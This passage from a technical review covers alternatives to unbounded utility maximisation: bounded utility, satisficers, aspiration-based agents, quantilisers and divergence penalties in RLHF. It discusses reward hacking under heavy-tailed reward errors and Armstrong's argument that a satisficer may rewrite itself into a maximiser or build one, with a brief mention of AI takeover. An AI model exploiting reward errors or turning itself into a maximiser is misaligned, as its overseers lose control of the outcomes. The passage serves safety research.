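These results do not show whether a model's utility is bounded. An agent with the bounded utility function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100) would value the 20-token gamble at 9.50 tokens, almost exactly the figure for GPT-5.6. This agent would look nearly risk-neutral at small stakes but would still prefer a certain 500 tokens to a 99% chance of any amount. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds. They acknowledge that safety researchers may care more about very unlikely extreme outcomes, and that choices between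 lotteries may not predict how a model acts in practice.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train the CARA function into four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, each with 8 to 13 traits, and trained each model to respond as it would if given the description. Training used 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to the allocation of computing power, but no menus of gambles with numerical probabilities.

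The tests used such menus. In one, the model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If it loses either bet, it loses the full $70,000. The first option has an expected gain of $14,280, and the second $678,800. But under the CARA function, both winning outcomes have a utility of almost 1, so the options are worth about 0.86 and 0.78. The test therefore rewards timidity by counting the first option as correct.

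The character-trained models were competitive on these menus with models trained directly on them. When the researchers changed the format, for example by removing the numbers or asking the model to act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. The menu-trained Qwen versions did so 46% to 57% of the time. For Gemma, the menu-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

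Training also had unwanted effects. The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues show that training can change which hypothetical gambles a model chooses, but not that a capable AI would turn down a real opportunity to take over.

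The 2025 benchmark *BioBlue* tests whether language models can bring simulated quantities to a target and hold them near it over many steps. It reports that some models did this well at first but later began increasing a quantity without limit. The simulations are simple and the models are now old, so the result is more a warning than a measure of current systems.

A more practical example is *SimulCost* (2026), which tests whether language models can choose settings for physics simulations without wasting computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning and logs found five recurring types of failure. In one, the model reached the required accuracy early but kept looking for an "optimal solution", although its instructions said that every attempt added to the total computing time. In another, it chose settings far finer than the task required. But some models made the opposite mistake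 and stopped as soon as the results met the target, ignoring signs that something was wrong. The extra searching resembles the paperclip agent's endless checks, but the experts classified it as a misunderstanding of the instructions, so it is weak evidence about how an agent that maximised a bounded utility function would behave.

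## Can the agent do without a best action?

A designer can also keep the utility function and the action set, and change only the agent's rule for choosing. The agent then looks for an action that meets a weaker standard than "no other action is better". This helps only if there is always an action that meets the standard and the designer can accept every action that does.

### Stopping close to the supremum

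The smallest change is to accept any ε-optimal action, one whose expected utility is within a chosen margin ε of the supremum. In the waiting game, stopping on day n falls short of the supremum by 1/n. With ε = 0.01, stopping on any day from day 100 on is ε-optimal.

If the supremum is finite, an ε-optimal action always exists. This follows from the definition of a supremum, so it holds even if the action set isn't compact or utility drops at a limit. If the supremum is infinite, no action comes within any finite distance of it. In the comments on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, one person thought that an agent naming integers could get arbitrarily close to the largest one, and another replied that the agent would still be infinitely far away. For the 1 − r puzzle, where the supremum is 1, a third commenter said he would name 1 divided by an enormous Busy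 Beaver number, take the resulting utility and move on.

An ε of 0.05 works much like the earlier cap of 0.95. The agent can stop on day 20 or later in the waiting game, and on day 200 or later in the slow game. But in the smaller game, where every payoff is 10% lower and the cap left the agent with no best plan, the ε-optimal agent can stop from day 18, for a payoff of 0.85, because its threshold is always 0.05 below the supremum. The agent therefore has to know the supremum, which a capped agent does not need to know.

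Choosing ε is as arbitrary as choosing a deadline, since a smaller ε always guarantees a better result. The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the utility function. Multiplying every utility by 100 leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but with ε still at 0.01 the agent would have to wait until day 10,000. If utility is bounded, the designer can avoid this by setting ε as a fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest values.

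The rule also leaves open which acceptable action the agent takes. An agent that picks a whole plan, such as stopping on day 100, can keep to it, because on day 100 it could gain at most 0.01 by waiting longer. A maximiser would have a reason to change its plan. But an agent that decides again each day, and accepts any choice that leaves a good enough result still possible, can wait forever, as it can under a cap.

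### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. In the waiting game, a threshold of 0.9 allows day 10 and every later day. The rule also works when the supremum is infinite. In Armstrong's Heaven and Hell deals, an agent with a threshold of 50 can accept 50 deals and leave. The rule fails only when no action reaches the threshold, as with a threshold of 0.95 in the smaller game.

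As with the repairs, the designer has to supply the threshold. A more serious objection, which Stuart Armstrong made in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), is that a satisficer may accept something the designer would never want. His example is an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips. It meets this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Unlike a maximiser, it then has no reason to make more or to keep counting the ones it has.

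Armstrong's argument is that such an agent has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser:

1. A maximiser makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not. So expected utility is at least as high if a maximiser is at work as if a satisficer is.
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, a maximiser could carry out that strategy or a better one. Becoming a maximiser therefore reaches the threshold too.
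3. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be much simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy, so it may well choose that.

The first step fails when there is no best action. In the waiting game, a maximiser that accepts every improvement waits for ever and gets 0, so a satisficer that can predict this has no reason to build such a maximiser. The objection still applies to tasks that have a best action, and to a successor that commits itself to a very late day.

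Several readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold could stay as it is. Armstrong agreed that it might, but an agent that has not yet done anything is usually below its threshold, and becoming a maximiser would be one acceptable way to get above it. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold does not help either. He expected such an agent to blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, so that it could not learn anything that would lower its expectations.

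One reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to reach its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine and, if she refuses them, ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected utility before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises her expected utility to exactly 9. Others pointed out that Sally could choose her whole strategy before the toss and would then have no need to rewrite herself. They are right about this example, but the strategy she would choose is the one a maximiser would follow.

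Another reply concerned whether the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Armstrong's satisficer uses the expected number, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of ten, even though it would almost certainly get nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility, but gets no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth, would reject the gamble and make nine paperclips. Armstrong regarded that agent as a maximiser with bounded utility. It avoids this gamble but has the same reason as the paperclip agent to keep checking its work.

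Even a satisficer that doesn't modify itself could build a maximiser to gather resources for it, and the maximiser might keep going after the satisficer had reached its threshold and stopped. A few readers were more hopeful. One thought that a satisficer might prefer modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. Another suggested giving it minimum levels for hundreds of things that people care about, since a plan that meets them all is less likely to ruin something left off the list.

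A satisficer might choose a harmless action for these reasons, but the rule does not require it to. Building a maximiser and making ten paperclips by hand are equally acceptable if both reach the threshold. Armstrong discussed this problem in his 2015 post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

### Aiming at a target

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a two-sided target. An agent content with 9 or 10 paperclips would then count 11 as a failure, which would give it a reason not to build a maximiser. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed a related idea in a project called SatisfIA. Their simplest agent has a target, or aspiration, for the expected total of some quantity and tries to hit it exactly.

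Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still get from each situation and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, find the value in that action's range that is closest to the target.
2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the target.
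4. In the new situation, set a new target that lies as far along the new range as the chosen action's value lay along its own range.

Suppose the agent wants three apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, so taking it yields an average of 2 to 4 apples, depending on how many packs the agent buys. The target of 3 is halfway along that range. If the bus arrives in time, the agent can get 3 to 6 apples. Its new target is again the halfway point, 4.5, so it tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two. If the bus is late, the agent gets no apples. The average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The agent could instead have walked, which always works, and bought one pack.

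The project has proved, by working backwards from the end of the task, that the agent exactly meets its target if its model of the world is correct, the target is within the initial range, and the task has finitely many situations and must end. The method can fail in the full waiting game, which need not end. If the target is 0.9, waiting always keeps it within range, because the range after waiting still runs from 0 up to 1. The agent can therefore wait every day and get 0.

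A deadline on day 20 prevents this, but the agent may still wait until that day. It then stops with probability 0.947, for a utility of 0.95, and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected utility is 0.9, as intended, but it has run a 5% risk of getting nothing when stopping on day 10 would have given it 0.9 for certain.

Many plans can usually meet a target, and the project aims to use that freedom to choose safe ones. But requiring an agent to meet a target only on average does not rule out extreme behaviour. For example, an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could meet that requirement by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

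Early attempts to favour moderate actions had mixed results. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets away from the ends of their ranges made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A similar rule about each day's harvest made it do nothing for four days and take extreme actions at the end. Both rules were based only on the next step. By spring 2024 the project was working on criteria based on later consequences, such as how much disorder the agent could cause, and was testing its designs in simple simulations.

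Armstrong's main worry is that an agent could get others to maximise on its behalf. The project leaves this problem for later work, and its rules do not yet prevent it. Even an agent with an exact target could build a maximiser with some probability, do nothing otherwise, and choose the probability so that the average outcome equals the target.

### Quantilisers

The designs so far select actions by utility alone, so an action nobody has ever tried is as acceptable as a familiar one with the same utility. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser also takes into account how normal an action is. It starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as those people usually take in the same position, ranks the actions by utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

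Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned with utility functions that omit something important. Her example, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser limits such damage even if nobody knows what the utility function leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why.

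Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops every action outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

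expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference distribution. Taylor also proved that no better guarantee is possible if we know only the average cost under the reference distribution.

A quantiliser does not need a best action or even a finite supremum, because every distribution over actions has a top tenth. In the waiting game, suppose the reference player stops each day with probability 5%. It waits beyond day 44 about 10.5% of the time and beyond day 45 about 9.9% of the time, so the top tenth is all days from day 46 on and a small share of day 45. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 samples from this top tenth, so it stops on day 45 or later and gets a payoff of at least 0.978. Its expected payoff is about 0.984, compared with 0.842 for the reference player. It never picks "never stop", because the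 reference player eventually stops with probability 1.

Suppose the designer forgot that each day does damage of 0.01. On average, the reference player stops on day 20, doing damage of 0.20, and the quantiliser stops on about day 65, doing damage of 0.65, well within the limit of 2. The quantiliser comes much closer to the limit if the damage falls only on late days. If stopping after day 45 does damage of 1, the reference player causes it 9.9% of the time and the quantiliser 99.4% of the time.

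The guarantee is therefore only as good as the reference distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilisers, among other decision rules, with a reference distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Treating outcomes as equally likely does not make the distribution safe. The value of q is arbitrary too. With q = 0.01, the agent stops on day 90 or later. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes more like a maximiser, and the earliest day on which it may stop gets later without limit.

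Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If the agent quantilises three linked decisions separately, each with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising over complete plans limits the factor to ten, but there are usually far too many plans to rank.

Carey also examined what happens if the omitted considerations can make an action better as well as worse. If they can add at most a fixed amount to any action's value, the quantiliser still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. Suppose the omitted considerations lower the reference player's average result by 1. With q = 0.1, they lower the quantiliser's average result by at most 10 if they can never raise an action's value, and by at most 19 if they can raise it by up to 1. If they can add any amount, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and copying the reference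 player is the safest policy. If there is a limit only on how much harm they can do, either copying or maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilising.

His experiments used three simulated tasks with flawed scoring rules. In one, the agent was supposed to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned. In all three, agents trained to maximise the reward exploited the flaws and did badly at the real task. Quantilisers did better than these agents. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including the only one where the guarantee applied.

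*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states qualify and the reward is false in two of them, the agent has a 98% chance of picking a good one. A maximiser would go to whichever state showed the highest reward, which might well be false. The paper calls this agent a quantiliser, but it could also be called a satisficer with a rule for choosing among acceptable states.

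Nobody has settled how to build a quantiliser on a large scale. Forethought, replying to a reader of its newsletter, called training one an open problem. A simple approximation is to draw n actions from the reference distribution and take the best. This makes no action more than n times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so the limit on expected cost still holds, with n in place of 1/q. But it guarantees no minimum quality for the action chosen. In the waiting game, the best of ten draws is earlier than day 45 about a third of the time.

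### Paying to leave a reference policy

A softer way to keep an agent near familiar behaviour is to subtract a penalty for departing from it. Developers do this when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict human judgements and the language model then learns to score highly. The agent maximises

expected utility under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

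where π is its policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that π takes. It is zero if the two policies are the same.

The optimal policy makes each action more likely according to its utility:

π*(a) = π₀(a) × e^(U(a)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the average of e^(U(a)/β) under the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives any policy π a score of β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The last term is zero only for π*, so π* is the single best policy.

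This works only if Z is finite. In borderline cases, we must also check that π* has finite expected utility. Bounded utility guarantees that Z is finite, so the penalty gives the waiting game a best policy even though the game has no best plan. The earlier result that randomising never helps does not apply, because the penalty increases when a policy concentrates on one day. The results below use the same reference player as before.

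| Penalty strength β | Most likely stopping day | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | about 0.945 |
| 0.01 | 44 | about 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 140 | about 0.993 |

With unbounded utility, the penalty may be too weak to give the agent a best policy. Suppose the reference player in the Heaven and Hell deals always accepts the first deal and leaves with probability 5% after each deal it accepts, and accepting k deals is worth k. Z is finite only if 0.95 × e^(1/β) is below 1, which requires β to be above about 19.5. The agent accepts about 39 deals on average at β = 40 and about 774 at β = 20, but it has no best policy at β = 19.

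If stopping on day n is worth 1.02ⁿ, no value of β is large enough. The reference player's expected utility is only about 1.6, but Z is infinite for every β. Suppose the agent copies the reference player except that, with probability 1 in 1,000, it makes sure to stop after day 500. Its expected utility rises to at least 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.018. If the day is instead 1,000 and the probability 1 in 100,000, its expected utility is at least 4,000 and the divergence is only about 0.0004. By choosing later days and smaller probabilities, the agent can raise its expected utility without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 is unaffected and stops on day 45 or later, as before.

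### When the errors have heavy tails

The payoffs in this last example are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the same failure can undermine RLHF. It treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than that model. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an answer whose reward greatly overstates its utility.

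There is also no optimum here, because these policies form an endless series with ever higher scores. Which one an agent ends up with depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence without limit, which might also raise true utility.

The result is better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, because weakening the penalty then raises true utility without limit, provided that true utility has no upper bound. This can fail without independence, even if the errors average zero at every level of true utility. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward contains such errors only for answers whose true utility is between −1 and 1. The highest rewards go mostly to answers in this range that have large positive errors. As selection for reward gets stronger,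 average true utility therefore levels off at 1, the top of the range.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar weakness in satisficers that pick at random among actions whose reward is above a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, average true utility approaches what it would be with no threshold as the threshold rises, since nearly every action that passes does so because of a large error. The same happens to a quantiliser as q shrinks.

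Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out whether real errors are heavy-tailed. On ordinary text from a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, despite a large divergence of about 13. They tested only two models, neither large, and their search could reach only a tiny part of all possible text.

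Bounding the reward prevents this failure only if the bound applies to each answer's reward. If the developer bounds only the average reward, the agent soon gains little by raising it and does better by cutting the penalty to nothing. Armstrong's reader drew the same distinction between capping paperclips and capping their expected number. Bounding each reward also has a drawback if the extremes are real. A share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to consider how large its biggest gains and losses were.

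### Stronger penalties

Other penalties grow faster when a policy makes a rare action much more common. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. When the agent in the example above moves a probability of 1 in 1,000 to days after day 500, its KL divergence is 0.018, but its chi-squared divergence is about 137,000.

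This divergence limits how much an agent can gain from errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy times the square root of the divergence. A heavy-tailed error can still have a finite standard deviation, so the limit applies in many cases where KL fails.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned reward is correlated with the true one under the reference policy, and prove that optimising it with their penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty's strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward and r is the correlation. The strength is 0.8σ when the correlation is 0.6, and zero when it is perfect. The designer no longer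 has to pick the strength arbitrarily but does need to know r, which is hard to measure when nobody can observe the true reward. The penalty applies to how often the agent visits each situation, not only to its choice of action there. In the paper's simulated tasks, penalising visits led to a higher true reward in every environment, and chi-squared often did better than KL.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of limits on how far a policy may depart from its reference, measured by the Rényi divergence of adjustable order α. At α = 1 this divergence equals KL, and α = 2 corresponds to chi-squared. For α above 1, the optimal policy normally gives zero probability to actions whose reward is below some threshold t. It multiplies the reference probability of each remaining action by (reward −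 t)^(1/(α − 1)), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This multiplier grows much more slowly with reward than the exponential in the KL formula, so extreme rewards have less influence.

With a higher order α, an optimal policy can exist even when the tails are heavier. If the payoff grows by 2% a day, α = 2 is enough. If it grows by 3% a day, α = 2 is not enough, but α = 3 is. As α increases, the exponent 1/(α − 1) approaches zero, so in the limit the policy treats all actions above the threshold alike, which makes it a quantiliser. Quantilisers and reference-policy penalties are therefore at opposite ends of one family. A quantiliser gives an answer however heavy the tails are, because it ignores how much better one acceptable action is than another.

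Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a policy within a fixed Rényi limit can raise the average reward by only a finite amount. They prove a similar result for taking the best of n answers. Both results limit how far the learned reward can be inflated, but they don't show that the answers get better.

They also trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They made the tails heavy by raising rewards to powers as high as ten, because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. With KL, a higher learned reward did not reliably go with a higher score from the stronger model. Higher orders of α made the relationship steadier. They found a similar benefit when the extreme rewards came from text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model. These experiments support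 the theory for heavy-tailed rewards, but do not establish how often such rewards occur in practice. The theory of KL penalties is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a wrong model under light-tailed noise, and leaves heavy tails to future work.
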